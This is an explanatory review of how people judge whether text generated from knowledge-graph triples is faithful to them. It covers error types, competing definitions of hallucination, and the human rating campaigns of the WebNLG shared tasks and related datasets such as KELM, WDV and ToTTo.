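# Human evaluation of factual faithfulness in text generated from knowledge graphs

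## How generated sentences can disagree with a knowledge graph

Human evaluation of factual faithfulness means asking people whether a computer-written text agrees with the facts the program had to express. These facts come from a knowledge graph, which stores facts as named relations between named things. DBpedia, whose contents are drawn from Wikipedia, is a large public example. In *Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning*, Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) used an English edition of DBpedia with 6.2 million entities (people, places, organisations and other named things).

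Each fact in such a graph is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Two triples about the American astronaut Alan Bean show the form:

- (Alan Bean, birthPlace, Wheeler Texas)
- (Alan Bean, birthYear, 1932)

The object of a triple can be a plain value, such as a year, or another entity. Wheeler is a town, so it can also be the subject of other triples. Shared names like this join separate facts into a graph.

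*Neural Wikipedian* (2017) points out that software handles triples easily, but people who do not know the technology find them hard to understand. Data-to-text systems are programs that address this by turning structured data, here a small set of triples, into sentences. For the two triples above, a good output is "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932."

Even a sentence that short requires several decisions, which Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) describe in *The WebNLG Challenge* using three triples about another astronaut, John Blaha. The program must find words for each relation, avoid repeating his name, and combine separate facts into one sentence. Developers of older systems wrote the rules by hand and sometimes took accuracy for granted. Neural systems learn from examples of data paired with text, and they can drop or invent a fact while writing fluent English. According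 to van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, fluency makes these errors worse because readers are more likely to believe a falsehood if it is well written.

### Types of error

| Type | Sentence | Compared with the two triples | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | Expresses both and adds nothing | Yes |
| Omission | Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas. | Leaves out the year | Yes |
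| Contradiction | Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942. | Conflicts with the year | No |
| Misspelt or swapped entity | Alan Dean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | Gives the wrong name | No, unless the reader takes it for a typing error |
| Unsupported addition | Alan Bean, whom NASA selected in 1963, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | Adds a fact found in neither triple | Yes |

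These types are less distinct than a table suggests. In the ordinary sense, a contradiction is any statement that conflicts with an input triple, whichever part of the triple it gets wrong. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for wrong or reversed relations, as when a text says that a novel wrote its author. It classes altered names and altered values as "entity corruptions", so the wrong birth year would count as one. Two studies that count contradictions may therefore be counting different things.

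Van Deemter proposes a tidier scheme, built on the logical relation "follows from". An evaluator asks whether the text follows from the triples, and then whether the triples follow from the text. The answers sort the possible outputs as follows:

- Both follow: text and triples match.
- The text follows from the triples, but not the reverse: the text is too weak. This is a pure omission.
- The triples follow from the text, but not the reverse: the text is too strong. This is a pure addition.
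- Neither follows, and the two are compatible: "Alan Bean joined NASA in 1963" is independent of the triples about his birth.
- Neither follows, and the two cannot both be true: the sentence with 1942 is an example.

Van Deemter's scheme was meant to repair earlier ones. One of them, Dušek and Kasner's 2020 scheme, defines hallucination as a text that does not follow from the input, and omission as an input that does not follow from the text. A text that says something irrelevant and a text that gives the wrong birth year are therefore both labelled as both hallucination and omission, although the mistakes are quite different. Van Deemter acknowledges that his scheme has gaps too. It records that something is missing but not how much, so a text that drops one triple out of seven is classed with a text that drops six. Misspelt names need separate treatment, and it is debatable whether they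 count as factual errors.

In the example, "born in 1942" conflicts with the second triple only because a person has just one birth year, a fact that neither triple contains. If the input had been (Alan Bean, occupation, astronaut), the sentence "Alan Bean was a painter" would not have contradicted it, because a person can have more than one occupation, and Bean was both. Evaluators therefore rely on what they know about a relation to decide whether a new value contradicts the input or adds to it.

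### Faithful to the input, true of the world

Faithfulness is agreement between a text and the triples it was generated from, whether or not those triples are true. The sentence about NASA's selection of Bean is true but not faithful, because neither of the two triples contains that fact. Conversely, if someone had mistyped Bean's birth year in the graph as 1923, the sentence "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1923" would be faithful but false.

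This also happens with real data. Lapalme (2023), in *Data-to-Text Bilingual Generation*, gave Microsoft Copilot seven triples about Bean and the Apollo 12 mission and told it to add no other facts. One of the triples was (Apollo_12, commander, David_Scott). Copilot wrote that David Scott commanded the mission, and Lapalme called the result excellent, which it was when judged against the triples. But Pete Conrad commanded Apollo 12, and Scott led the backup crew. An annotator who relied on their own knowledge of spaceflight history would have marked an error, while one who had only the triples would have found none. A system that changed the name to Conrad without saying so would have been accurate but unfaithful to the triples.

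Whether truth or faithfulness to the graph matters more depends on the purpose. Readers presumably care about truth. Faithfulness is the fairer test for comparing data-to-text systems, because a system should not be penalized for mistakes in a graph it did not compile. Van Deemter's scheme leaves out truth for this kind of task and covers only whether the output matches the input.

Omissions are hard to place in this contrast because a sentence that leaves out a fact may contain nothing false. It can still mislead, as in Van Deemter's example of a weather forecast that does not mention a coming hurricane. Listeners will reasonably conclude that there is none.

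### Why additions are hard to classify

A knowledge graph never contains every true fact, and a data-to-text system usually receives only a small part of the graph. For example, Gardent and colleagues made their inputs by collecting the facts within five links of an entity, such as an astronaut, and using a program to select small, coherent sets of them. The absence of a triple is therefore not evidence that a statement is false.

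The statement that NASA selected Bean in 1963 is an unsupported addition when the input is only the two triples about his birth. It would be faithful to Lapalme's seven triples, which include (Alan_Bean, selectedByNasa, 1963). An annotator who has only the two triples can tell that the statement is not in them, but not whether it is true. Checking its truth would require another source and would be a judgment of something other than faithfulness.

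Some additions are close to being inferences. A reader can tell from the town's name that Bean was born in Texas, and can work out with basic geography that he was born in the United States. His birthplace makes it very likely, though not certain, that he was American, but nothing in the two triples suggests that he was an astronaut. Annotators have to decide whether to count such additions as hallucination. Van Deemter met this problem in a pilot study of commercial advertisements, where some texts contained information that was missing from the input but highly probable given it, and he leaves the question open. Word choice raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Priyanka and colleagues report outputs that use "county seat" for the relation "largest city" and "official language" for "language", and both phrases mean slightly more than the graph does.

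On their evidence, the difficulty is common enough to matter. One of the researchers checked outputs from two systems on the same 110 sets of triples, and a second settled the disputed cases. T5-large, an older kind of model trained specifically for the task, produced contradictions or corrupted entities in 10 outputs and unsupported additions in 3, and it left out at least one triple in 11. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent large language model given a prompt and a few examples, produced no contradictions or corrupted entities and only one omission, but it made unsupported additions in 9 outputs. These counts are small and come from one annotator's reading, but they suggest that newer systems may make fewer of the errors that are easy to recognise and more of the kind that people find hardest to define.

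### Narrow and broad uses of "hallucination"

Researchers often call these errors hallucinations, a term that causes much confusion. In an early, narrow use from document summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if the source document doesn't support every part of it. The error is intrinsic if it misrepresents material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the terms to data-to-text generation, where intrinsic hallucinations contradict the input and extrinsic ones add to it. Neither paper's two categories cover omissions.

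Once large language models were answering questions without a source document, the term "hallucination" spread to cover false statements about the world. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe extrinsic hallucination as output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. The statement that NASA selected Bean in 1963 is therefore an extrinsic hallucination if only the two triples count, but not if the evaluator may look it up. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose a stricter definition that covers only wrong answers a model gives with confidence, which would seem to exclude true additions. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

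*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recommends specifying the reference world, the body of facts that counts as correct, before claiming a hallucination. For text generated from knowledge graphs, this means deciding whether annotators check against the input triples, the whole graph or reality. The plainer terms "omission", "contradiction" and "unsupported addition" make this choice easier to see.

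### Reference texts, overlap scores and human judges

Checking every output by hand is slow, so developers mostly rely on overlap scores, commonly BLEU, METEOR and chrF++. These scores measure how closely the words or characters in a system's output match those in reference texts, which people have written for the same triples.

Word-overlap metrics can score a false sentence above a true one. Suppose the reference is "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932." Changing the year to 1942 makes the sentence false but keeps eight of its nine words, while the accurate paraphrase "Wheeler, Texas, is the birthplace of Alan Bean, whose life began in 1932" shares only six, in a different order. Priyanka and colleagues give real cases of faithful outputs with low overlap, including "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", for which the references had phrasings such as "The language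 in Austria is Austrian German." The review *Text Generation* (2024) concludes that most automatic metrics do not correlate with faithfulness or factuality. Researchers therefore still ask people to judge the text, and use those judgements to test the automatic scores.

### The WebNLG data

Most of the evidence on how people make these judgements comes from one data set, WebNLG, which pairs sets of one to seven DBpedia triples with English texts by crowdworkers. To build it, Gardent and colleagues first replaced obscure relation names with clearer ones. Crowdworkers then wrote sentences for single triples, and in other tasks they were asked to merge such sentences into natural-sounding texts for larger sets. Five people answered three questions about each merged text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". A text failed if three of the five answered no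 to any question. This check removed 8.7% of the corpus.

That question covers both omissions and additions, so a "no" doesn't show which the judge noticed. But it does define the task. A WebNLG text is supposed to express every triple and nothing else, whereas a summary may leave out minor points, so both kinds of error are fairly well defined. In many other datasets, the texts weren't written to express the data exactly, because the makers matched existing texts to data automatically. Gardent and colleagues checked 50 random pairs from one such dataset, which matches Wikipedia infoboxes to article text, and found none in which the data and text matched.

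The version of WebNLG for the first public competition, in 2017, had 25,298 pairs of data and text covering 9,674 distinct sets of triples, in 15 categories such as astronauts, airports and food. *The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger version with about 45,000 English texts for some 16,700 sets, and a Russian portion made of machine translations that crowdworkers corrected. Most sets have two or three reference texts, so overlap scores can compare a generated text with more than one acceptable wording.

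The references have some flaws. For the 2020 edition, the organisers had to add missing facts to some existing texts. For newly collected texts, they replaced the five-person check with a spellchecker and quality checks that mainly tested whether the entities in the triples appeared in the text. Such a test will catch a missing birthplace, but not a text that names Alan Bean and Wheeler, Texas, and gets the relation between them wrong.

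## Rating campaigns in the WebNLG shared tasks

A shared task is a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same inputs so that the organisers can compare the outputs. WebNLG held three that included human ratings, in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Each time, people read a whole text next to its triples and scored it, without marking where any mistake was. The biggest change was in how the organisers asked about facts. They used a single question in 2017, three separate questions in 2020, and yes-or-no questions in 2023.

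### 2017: one score for meaning

Nine systems took part in 2017, counting the organisers' own baseline. Some worked from grammars or templates, and others treated the job as translation, with triples as the source language. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, sampled 223 inputs of one to five triples, spread almost evenly over 15 categories. That gave about 2,000 generated texts, and three crowdworkers rated each one on three-point scales. *Data-QuestEval* (2021), which later used these ratings to test an automatic metric, gives the questions:

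- **Semantic adequacy:** "does the text correctly represent the meaning in the data?"
- **Grammaticality:** is the text grammatically correct?
- **Fluency:** does the text sound fluent and natural?

For semantic adequacy, 1 meant incorrect, 2 medium and 3 correct, according to *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020).

The two triples about Alan Bean show that this one score has to cover omissions, errors and additions. "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932" clearly deserves a 3. If the text leaves out the year, the rater has to decide whether "correct but incomplete" amounts to medium. If it gives the year as 1942, one triple is right and the other wrong, which might also be medium. The sentence that adds Bean's selection by NASA represents everything in the data, so one rater could give it a 3 while another took off a point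 for the extra fact.

In the WebNLG ratings, a true but incomplete text can receive the same average adequacy score as one that states a fact not in the data. For one input, the triples located the 3Arena, a concert venue, in Dublin, and Dublin in the Republic of Ireland. A system produced only "3arena is in dublin", and the raters gave it 1, 2 and 1 for adequacy. For another, the triples gave the footballer Alaa Abdul-Zahra's club as Al Kharaitiyat and the club's manager as Amar Osim. The output, "amar osim has been manager of a c cesena", names a different club and omits the player. It received 2, 1 and 1, so both texts average 1.33.

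Classifying each text as correct or incorrect also requires a cut-off. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* counts a text as correct if its average score is at least 2.5. With three raters, a text needs at least two 3s and a 2, so it fails if one rater gives it a 1, even if the other two give it a 3. "Ayam penyet is a dish from malaysia and indonesia" expresses both of its triples but would fail because its scores were 1, 3 and 3.

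*Step-by-Step* (2019), which compared two systems, used a more detailed check on the same inputs. The first author recorded, for every triple, whether the text expressed it, omitted it, or stated a different relation between the two entities, and also counted the facts that each text repeated or invented. This check would have distinguished the 3Arena text from the one about Osim, but it took an expert's time, whereas the crowdworkers only had to choose a number.

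The grammar-based system FORGe received high human scores on every criterion in the 2017 campaign, both for categories that appeared in the training data and for new ones. Castro Ferreira and colleagues therefore made it the baseline in 2020, expecting it to do well on facts and less well on style.

### 2020: three questions about facts

In 2020 the organisers had people rate the English output of 14 teams, two versions of FORGe, and the human reference texts. They drew 178 inputs at random from the test data, controlling for the number of triples. Each input had 17 texts, making about 3,000 in all, and the organisers aimed for three ratings of each text. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a qualification test. They earned 15 cents for a text based on one to three triples and 20 cents for a longer one.

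Each page of the task dealt with one text. The rater saw instructions describing the criteria, then the set of triples, then the text. Under the description of each criterion was a slider from 0 to 100, which the rater moved to show how far they agreed that the text met it. The five criteria were as follows (a "predicate" is the relation in a triple):

- **Data coverage:** "Does the text include descriptions of all predicates presented in the data?"
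- **Relevance:** Does the text describe only predicates found in the data, with their subjects and objects?
- **Correctness:** Where the text describes a predicate from the data, does it give the right object and introduce the subject adequately?
- **Text structure:** Is the text grammatical, well structured and in acceptable English?
- **Fluency:** Does the text progress naturally, form a coherent whole and make easy reading?

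The first three divide up what semantic adequacy had covered in 2017. Applied literally to the Alan Bean example, they and the two language criteria should produce roughly these scores:

| Text | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness | Text structure | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | High | High | High | High | High |
| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas. | Low | High | High | High | High |
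| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942. | High | Unclear | Low | High | High |
| Alan Dean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | High | Unclear | Low | High | High |
| Alan Bean, whom NASA selected in 1963, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932. | High | Low | High | High | High |
| Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas. Alan Bean was born in 1932. | High | High | High | High | Lower |
| Alan Bean he born Wheeler, Texas, and year 1932. | High | High | High | Low | Low |

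The sentence with 1942 describes a birth year, so it covers the predicate but gets the object wrong. The relevance rating is unclear because the definition of relevance also mentions subjects and objects. A strict rater could mark the text down twice for one error because 1942 isn't in the data.

"Correctness" is narrower than it sounds, because it applies only to predicates that are in the data. If the text had added that NASA selected Bean in 1953, which is false, its correctness score should have stayed high and only its relevance score would have fallen. These scores therefore don't distinguish true additions from false ones, which suits a test of faithfulness.

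The criteria also don't specify how many points to deduct for a missing triple. If a text expresses four of five triples, one rater might give it 80 because it includes four-fifths of the facts, and another might give it 20 because it doesn't include all of them.

### From raw scores to ranks

People use a 100-point slider differently. Some rarely go below 80, while others spread their scores over the whole range. To reduce the effect of these habits, Castro Ferreira and colleagues converted each score to a z-score, which measures how far it lies from that rater's own average:

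z = (score − rater's mean) ÷ rater's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rater's scores spread around their mean. Suppose one rater has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, and another has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15. If both give a text 85, the z-score is −1 for the first rater, who scores higher on average, and +1 for the second.

The organisers averaged the z-scores for each text, then averaged those means across each system's texts. The method works best if every rater sees a similar mix of good and bad texts. A rater who received mostly bad texts would have a low mean, so an ordinary text would get a higher z-score than it should.

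Ranks came from the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which orders two systems' scores together and checks whether one system's scores are higher than chance would explain. Systems shared a rank if the test found no significant difference between them and the best system in their group. Two systems that shared first place may still differ in quality, because a small sample or widely scattered scores can keep the test from detecting a difference.

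Converting raw scores to z-scores changed some systems' positions. On data coverage, a system called bt5 had a higher raw average than the 2020 version of FORGe (93.8 against 92.9), but FORGe had a slightly higher average z-score and ranked first, with bt5 second.

### The English results in 2020

The table gives average raw scores, with ranks in brackets. The systems are in order of fluency.

| Source of text | Type | Coverage | Relevance | Correctness | Text structure | Fluency |
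|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBConvAI | Neural | 93.2 (2) | 93.9 (2) | 92.7 (1) | 93.1 (1) | 90.8 (1) |
| Amazon AI (Shanghai) | Neural | 94.4 (1) | 95.2 (1) | 93.5 (1) | 93.0 (1) | 90.3 (1) |
| OSU Neural NLG | Neural | 95.1 (1) | 94.6 (1) | 93.4 (1) | 92.4 (1) | 90.1 (1) |
| **Human references** | Human | 95.4 (1) | 94.4 (1) | 94.1 (1) | 92.1 (1) | 89.8 (1) |
| NUIG-DSI | Neural | 92.1 (2) | 94.1 (1) | 92.1 (1) | 91.6 (1) | 88.9 (2) |
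| bt5 | Neural | 93.8 (2) | 95.2 (1) | 93.6 (1) | 91.9 (1) | 88.7 (2) |
| cuni-ufal | Neural | 93.3 (2) | 94.6 (1) | 91.6 (1) | 90.8 (1) | 87.6 (2) |
| TGen | Neural | 88.2 (3) | 92.6 (1) | 88.6 (2) | 89.0 (1) | 86.2 (2) |
| CycleGT | Neural | 91.2 (3) | 93.4 (1) | 89.8 (2) | 87.9 (2) | 84.8 (3) |
| FORGe 2020 | Rule-based | 92.9 (1) | 93.8 (1) | 91.8 (1) | 87.4 (2) | 82.4 (3) |
| FORGe 2017 | Rule-based | 92.1 (2) | 92.6 (2) | 90.1 (2) | 85.7 (2) | 80.9 (4) |
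| DANGNT-SGU | Rule-based | 95.3 (1) | 94.9 (1) | 92.5 (1) | 83.5 (3) | 78.6 (4) |
| RALI | Rule-based | 95.2 (1) | 94.8 (1) | 92.1 (1) | 81.8 (3) | 77.8 (4) |
| ORANGE-NLG | Neural | 80.0 (5) | 79.9 (4) | 75.0 (4) | 80.5 (3) | 75.7 (5) |
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab | Neural | 84.7 (4) | 85.3 (3) | 80.8 (3) | 80.2 (3) | 75.2 (5) |
| NILC | Neural | 81.6 (4) | 83.5 (3) | 76.7 (3) | 80.5 (3) | 74.9 (5) |
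| UPC-POE | Neural | 75.8 (6) | 82.1 (4) | 74.4 (4) | 78.5 (4) | 72.3 (5) |

The rule-based systems show most clearly why separate questions were useful. RALI, which Lapalme built from 200 hand-written sentence templates, scored 95.2 for coverage, almost the same as the human references, but only 77.8 for fluency, 12 points below the references. DANGNT-SGU has a similar profile. Both systems share first rank with the references on all three factual criteria. An overall quality score would have put them in the middle of the table and hidden how rarely they lost information.

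The best neural systems matched the references on both facts and fluency. The organisers suggest that systems built on the pretrained language model BART covered less of the data than those built on T5, another pretrained model. Their results only partly support this, since FBConvAI used BART but had a higher raw coverage score than three of the six T5 systems.

The references averaged about 95 out of 100 for coverage and 94 for relevance, although a reference is supposed to express all the triples and nothing else. Some references may have had real flaws, and some raters may have been reluctant to move a slider to 100. The references' score is therefore a better guide to the top of the scale than 100 is. It isn't fully independent, though, because the organisers removed raters who gave the English references low scores on several criteria, which would tend to raise the references' score.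 The organisers were cautious about claiming that machines had matched people, pointing out that WebNLG has a limited vocabulary and that its texts tend to express the same relation in similar ways.

### New entities and new categories

In the sample, 54 inputs had categories and entities that could have appeared in the systems' training data. Another 37 came from familiar categories but had new entities, such as the Chinese astronaut Nie Haisheng. The remaining 87 came from three new categories: films, scientists and musical works. Some of the relations in these might not have appeared in a neural system's training data, so the system would have to express them without having trained on examples.

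| Source of text | Coverage: familiar | Coverage: new entities | Coverage: new categories | Correctness: familiar | Correctness: new entities | Correctness: new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Amazon AI (Shanghai) | 94.1 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 94.7 | 92.9 |
| RALI | 93.8 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 93.3 | 92.1 |
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab | 92.2 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 84.1 | 73.4 |
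| ORANGE-NLG | 92.6 | 78.1 | 72.9 | 91.5 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| NILC | 94.4 | 84.9 | 72.2 | 93.1 | 78.3 | 65.9 |
| UPC-POE | 82.2 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 84.9 | 75.0 | 67.6 |

On familiar categories, NILC had the highest relevance score of all, 96.3, and its coverage was close to that of the references. On new categories, its coverage fell by 22 points and its correctness by 27. Its overall coverage score of 81.6 is a poor guide to its performance on either group, and would have been higher if the organisers had sampled fewer texts from new categories such as films and scientists. Scores for the stronger neural systems and the rule-based ones barely dropped. TGen's coverage score was higher on new categories (89.9) than on familiar ones (81.7).

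The smaller groups also make ties more likely. On the 37 inputs with new entities, 11 of the 17 sources of text share first rank for coverage, compared with six on the full sample.

A parallel campaign in Russian used 110 inputs, all from familiar categories. Its baseline was FORGe's English output put through Google Translate. Raters gave this baseline 93.2 for coverage, a shared first rank, but 80.8 for correctness, the lowest score of all. Translation had apparently kept the facts but garbled them, which a single adequacy score could not have shown. The bt5 system beat the Russian references on every criterion except coverage. The organisers attributed its lead to the quality of the references, which were corrected machine translations.

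### 2023: yes or no

The third campaign moved to Breton, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have far less training data, and included Russian again. In *The 2023 WebNLG Shared Task on Low Resource Languages*, Cripwell, Belz and colleagues (2023) kept a scale only for fluency, from 1 to 5. Raters gave separate yes-or-no answers on whether a text was free of omissions, additions and unnecessary repetition.

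The organisers recruited professional translators through agencies and trained them online to rate the texts. In each language, the translators rated texts for 100 inputs. Each translator saw every input once and an equal number of texts from each source. This was fair to the systems, but it meant that only one person rated each text, whereas earlier campaigns had generally used three.

The results below are for the three languages with usable ratings. The organisers didn't run an evaluation for Breton because only one team's system was entered, and they judged the Russian ratings too unreliable to count. Each percentage is the share of texts that the translators found free of the error.

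| Language | Source of text | Fluency (1–5) | No additions | No omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | Human references | 3.28 | 90% | 84% |
| | DCU-NLG-PBN | 3.25 | 86% | 77% |
| | IREL | 2.67 | 60% | 47% |
| | CUNI-Wue | 2.35 | 45% | 33% |
| Maltese | Human references | 4.27 | 89% | 85% |
| | DCU-NLG-PBN | 4.06 | 91% | 86% |
| | IREL | 3.74 | 69% | 56% |
| | CUNI-Wue | 3.34 | 52% | 46% |
| Irish | Human references | 4.07 | 81% | 82% |
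| | DCU-NLG-PBN | 3.83 | 83% | 85% |
| | IREL | 3.39 | 65% | 58% |
| | DCU/TCD-FORGe | 3.35 | 84% | 81% |
| | CUNI-Wue | 2.98 | 55% | 51% |

DCU-NLG-PBN prompted GPT-3.5 with a few examples to write English text, then translated it with Google Translate. It was not trained on WebNLG data, yet its scores did not differ significantly from those of the references on any criterion in any of the three languages. Two of the organisers had built it, so the organising team hid the systems' names from the raters and released all the scores. In Irish, the rule-based version of FORGe was as accurate as the references but clearly less fluent, which repeated the pattern of 2020. Repetition was too rare for the scores on that criterion to distinguish most of the systems.

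"Not significantly different" is weak evidence here because, with 100 yes-or-no answers per system, only large differences are significant. In Irish, the references were judged free of additions 81% of the time and IREL's texts 65%, and even that difference was not significant.

The 2023 campaign dropped the separate question about correctness that had been used in 2020. *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages with Out-of-the-box Large Language Models* (2024) compares the English scores from the two years by matching relevance to the question about additions and coverage to the question about omissions, which leaves correctness without a counterpart. If the data gives Alan Bean's birth year as 1932 and the text says 1942, a rater would presumably report an omission because 1932 is missing, an addition because 1942 isn't in the data, or both. Van Deemter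 criticised the same overlap in the earlier definitions of hallucination and omission, and it may partly explain why Cripwell and colleagues found that the two answers tended to go together.

### What the averages can and cannot reveal

The average scores are useful for comparing systems on the same inputs. They showed that templates could preserve facts but read badly, and that some neural systems failed on new material. Identifying particular errors from an average is much harder.

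A system that is safe to use and one that sometimes fails completely can have the same average coverage score. Raters could have produced RALI's 2020 average of 95.2 by giving nearly every text about 95, with no fact missing from any of them, or by scoring 169 of the 178 texts at 100 and the other nine close to zero.

Yes-or-no answers are easier to interpret. If 84% of texts are rated as having no omissions, a translator saw something missing in 16 out of 100. Like van Deemter's scheme, though, these answers don't measure how much is missing.

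The scores can't show how an error arose either. CUNI-Wue translated English texts from Amazon AI's system, which had scored 94.4 for coverage in 2020, into Welsh. The translators who evaluated the Welsh texts found only 33% free of omissions. Most of the omissions probably arose in translation, although the 2020 score is a slider average and isn't directly comparable with a percentage. Finding out whether names, dates or whole relations had disappeared would require comparing each text with its triples.

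## What annotators check the text against, and tests with altered facts

An annotator's verdict on whether a text matches its triples depends partly on what else the annotator can consult. Some researchers provide only the triples, while others add short descriptions of the entities, a human-written reference text or links to web pages. This extra material makes obscure triples easier to understand, but it also contains facts that the system never received, and an annotator may accept a text that mentions them.

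### Triples alone

Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, set out to convert all of English Wikidata, a public, volunteer-edited knowledge graph, into text. Their system, TEKGEN, turned 45 million triples into about 18 million sentences, which they released as the KELM corpus. The triples had no reference texts from which to compute overlap scores, so people had to rate the output.

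The evaluation covered 200 groups of up to five triples, each group with a single subject. Eight volunteers, all linguists or specialists in language technology, rated the texts from 1 to 5 for semantics and for fluency, with two volunteers rating each text. A 5 for semantics meant that the text captured the full meaning and contained no hallucinations. Omissions, errors and additions therefore all lowered the same score, as they had in the 2017 WebNLG campaign.

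TEKGEN averaged 4.36 for semantics and 4.60 for fluency. A T5 model trained only on WebNLG averaged 3.97 and 4.15 on the same groups. Another T5 model, trained only on Wikipedia sentences that a program had matched to triples, averaged 2.73 for semantics from its one annotator. Such sentences often contain facts that are missing from the triples, so a model trained on them learns to add some. Given only the dates of birth and death of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, a model at this stage of training called him "an Albanian actor". A rater can mark this as unfaithful without knowing anything about Maiava, because neither triple mentions an occupation. For the same reason, "wrestler" would have been just as unfaithful, even though it is true.

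Even when raters see only the triples, it can be unclear which facts the triples contain. One group of triples described a footballer's years at the club Tigres UANL, and TEKGEN's sentence began "Edu, who was born in 1949". None of the triples had birth year as its relation. The year came from his Wikidata label, "Edu (footballer, born 1949)", which distinguishes him from other people called Edu. A rater has to decide whether information in a label counts as a fact given by the triples.

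Another group of triples, about the Caucasus Mountains, included one that only recorded the mountains' Wikidata category. TEKGEN left it out, which is strictly an omission, though readers would not miss it. The WebNLG-trained model expressed it as "The Caucasus Mountains is categorised as a Caucasus Mountains."

### Labels, aliases and descriptions

Wikidata's labels are often too terse for an outsider to interpret. Amaral, Rodrigues and Simperl (2022), in *WDV*, therefore gave raters more help. Their data set pairs 7,607 single triples from 20 themes, such as mountains, paintings and chemical compounds, with one sentence each from a T5 model trained on WebNLG. Crowdworkers judged 1,426 of the sentences in two separate tasks:

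- **Fluency:** workers saw only the sentence and scored it from 0 to 5.
- **Adequacy:** workers saw the sentence and the triple, along with labels, alternative names and short descriptions. They answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the sentence and triple conveyed the same information. Anyone who did not answer "yes" had to say whether the sentence or some part of the triple was to blame.

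At least five workers did each task. Amaral and colleagues mixed in items with known answers, including sentences attached to the wrong triple, to catch careless workers. Almost 93% of the sentences received a majority of "yes" votes for adequacy, and over 96% had a median fluency score of at least 3, where 3 meant comprehensible text with minor grammatical errors.

The two tasks show how much the extra material can matter. "Eve Towards the Light is 268 centimetres high" describes a painting. Workers who saw the sentence alone gave it a median fluency of 2, presumably because they did not understand "Eve Towards the Light". Every worker who saw it with the triple and descriptions accepted it as adequate. The questions also differed between the tasks, so the descriptions may not explain the whole difference. But Amaral and colleagues count this among the sentences that the crowd misread.

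Descriptions did not prevent all misreadings. A majority of annotators answered "no" for 78 sentences, but on inspection 38% of these, about 30, turned out to be faithful. One was "Craig-y-llyn is designated as a Site of Special Scientific Interest". Counting these misread sentences as faithful would lower the share of sentences with a majority "no" from 5.5% to 3.4%.

The opposite mistake also occurred. From the triple (Decius, child, Hostilian), the model produced "Decius is a child of Hostilian", and 40% of the workers accepted the sentence even though the Roman emperor Decius was Hostilian's father. The label "child" is ambiguous unless the reader knows that Wikidata puts the parent first, and Amaral and colleagues suggest "has child" instead. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, made this change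 after a pilot in which both crowdworkers and ChatGPT confused the direction of the relation. For this kind of error, a clearer relation name may help more than extra facts about the entities.

### Reference texts and the rest of the table

*ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses Wikipedia tables instead of a knowledge graph, but the task is similar. A system receives a table with a few highlighted cells, plus details such as the page title, and has to describe those cells in one sentence. To make the references, annotators took Wikipedia sentences and deleted whatever the table did not support.

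In ToTTo's human evaluation, judges assessed 500 random outputs from each of two systems. They counted a sentence as faithful if every piece of information was supported by "either the table or one of the references". Allowing references can save judges some work. In one reference, a player "finished his eleven NFL seasons with 8,189 rushing yards", but "eleven" appears nowhere in the table, so a judge using only the table would have to count the rows. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 21% required reasoning and 12% required background information.

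| Source of text | Faithful | Highlighted cells covered | Less informative than a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 93.6% | 94.8% | 18.3% |
| BERT-to-BERT (Books) | 76.2% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| BERT-to-BERT (Books and Wikipedia) | 73.6% | 87.3% | 53.9% |

For the first row, Parikh and colleagues treated one reference as a system's output and had judges compare it with the table and the other references. The judges found 6.4% of these sentences unfaithful, even though annotators had edited them to remove unsupported content.

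The last two columns both concern missing information, but their results differ. The better system came within six percentage points of the references when checked against the highlighted cells, yet it was less informative about half the time when compared with other people's sentences. A reference can include more than the highlighted cells, so a text that covers every cell may still look incomplete beside it.

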